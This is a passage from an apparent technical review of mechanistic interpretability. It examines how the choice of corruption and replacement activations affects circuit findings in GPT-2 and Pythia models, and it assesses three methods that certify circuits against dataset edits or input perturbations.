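The evidence from Makou and colleagues supports a claim such as "this model has a copying mechanism that many edge sets capture" and counts against "the mechanism consists of these edges". It also shows that low overlap between edge sets is, on its own, weak evidence of separate mechanisms. It doesn't overturn the results on templates, because Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the form of the prompt. Running each template's circuit on the other templates' prompts would test more directly whether the mechanisms are separate.

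### How the experimenter corrupts and replaces

Researchers have known for years that the choice of patch affects the result, and newer methods haven't removed the problem. Zhang and Nanda found in 2023 that the heads identified depend on the corruption used. In 2024, Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the IOI circuit by replacing single connections instead of whole heads.

Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word embeddings in GPT-2 small, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and their overlap was most erratic at around 0.2. A study that uses only one strength cannot show whether it would find the same circuit at another.

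The replacement values matter as much. Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all their copying circuits, added those specific to one level of word frequency, and measured the gain in accuracy at that level:

| Model | Gain with activations from other prompts | Gain with average activations | Gain with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 points | 40.1 points | 12.7 points |
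| Pythia-410m | 45.0 points | 36.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Pythia-1b | 51.3 points | 42.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 points | 14.1 points | 0.4 points |

How important the same edges look varies from vital to useless across the columns. When activations were replaced with zeros, the circuits in the three larger models fell to near-chance performance, so a gain close to zero in those cases is mainly evidence that the intervention broke the network.

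A result that is significant under one replacement method but not another doesn't show that the methods disagree. Makou and colleagues give this warning about a second task, but it also applies to one of their own arguments. When they replaced activations with ones from other prompts, edges helped slightly more at their own word frequency than at others, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. It wasn't significant with zeros or averages, which they take as a sign that it came from the replacement method. But in Pythia-1b, the estimated difference was larger with averages than with activations from other prompts (6.9 points against 2.8), though noisier.

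Researchers also differ in whether they leave intact only the selected edges or every outgoing connection of any component that has a selected edge. The edges common to all of Makou and colleagues' circuits scored between 0.12 and 0.62 by the first method, depending on the model, and between 0.51 and 0.99 by the second. Since no replacement method is clearly right, a claim is safer if it holds under several that the experimenter chose in advance.

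### Circuits that survive edits to the dataset

Three recent methods replace this kind of checking with formal guarantees. Each guarantee covers a stated range of changes:

| Method | What may change | What stays the same | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | A few examples in the dataset used for the search | Whether a component belongs to the circuit | Image classifiers such as ResNet-101, and GPT-2 small |
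| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Inputs or replacement activations, within a continuous range | The circuit's output, to within a set tolerance of the model's | Small image classifiers |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | Every word's embedding, by a small amount | Features of a head's attention, such as the word it attends to most | Up to GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters |

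None of these guarantees provides a false-positive rate for a mechanism claim or a confidence interval for an effect. A search might select the same set of heads on every version of the dataset, and the guarantee would be equally strong whether those heads carried a name or a pointer.

Anani and colleagues run an existing circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, deleting each example with probability $p$. A component enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits. The method certifies a component as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share, and makes no decision about the rest, which it leaves out. The guarantee covers any combination of up to

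$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions. With $p$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95, the settings for the main image experiments, $r$ is 1. Deleting 99% of examples each time would raise it to 59, the largest value Anani and colleagues report, but the search must then work from 1% of the data.

Random deletion removes all $r$ edited examples with probability $p^r$, and the search then receives the same examples from either dataset. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. To ensure that a share above $\tau$ doesn't fall below one half, $p^r$ must be at least $1.5 - \tau$.

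This argument shows only that a component keeps its majority, which is slightly less than the paper promises. Suppose a component appears in every subset where one particular prompt survives deletion, and in 92% of the others. Its share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.952, so it passes the 0.95 threshold. Removing that prompt from the dataset lowers the share to 0.92, and the method no longer certifies the component. The paper's 0.1% failure probability covers only the error from estimating vote shares with 1,000 subsets.

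On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached perfect accuracy with 13% of the edges, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%. Certified circuits in ResNet-101 scored 94% on a set of difficult photographs where the full network scored 7%, but the image results are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% for crocodiles. A circuit can therefore be stable and accurate by this measure without doing what the full network does.

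### Proofs over a continuous range

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the circuit with the full network by joining them into one larger network. A verifier, which is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on outputs, then checks that the outputs of the two never differ by more than a set tolerance. One version of the check covers every input in a small neighbourhood of each chosen image, with the replacement activations fixed. The other keeps the image fixed and covers all replacement activations that the network produces over a range of inputs.

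The search removes one component at a time and keeps the removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement. An ordinary search checks circuits on sampled inputs instead, and on four image datasets only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits it found stayed within the tolerance over the whole neighbourhood. The proven circuits all did, by construction, and were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they averaged 19 filters, compared with 16 for the ordinary search, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

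The second version concerns the choice of replacement values. Of the circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% stayed faithful over the full range of replacements. The proof shows that a circuit's faithfulness does not depend on one arbitrary replacement, but only for the chosen images and range. It does not show whether a different circuit would pass the same check.

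*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* computes bounds on where a single head in a language model can attend, and these bounds hold for every embedding within a small distance of a real sentence's. The paper applies the method to heads 0.1 and 0.10 in GPT-2 small, both of which Wang and colleagues had labelled Duplicate Token heads. On 60 IOI sentences, head 0.10 attended to the earlier copy of the name every time and head 0.1 did so 36 times. For embedding changes of up to 0.0005, the method could certify that the most-attended word stayed the same on all 60 sentences for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1.

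That is a real difference between two heads with the same label, though it concerns very small changes to the embeddings. For head 0.10, the method certified 95% of sentences at 0.001 and none at 0.002. Changes of that size are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the proof doesn't cover sentences with a different name. The failure at 0.002 doesn't show that the head fails on ordinary text, because the bound covers the worst possible change to every embedding at once.

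The guarantee is also weaker beyond the first layer. The first-layer bounds follow from the mathematics alone, but the reported results for later layers use an error term that the researchers estimate by sampling and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is good evidence but not a proof. The attention results for GPT-2 cover its first two layers, whereas the Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10.
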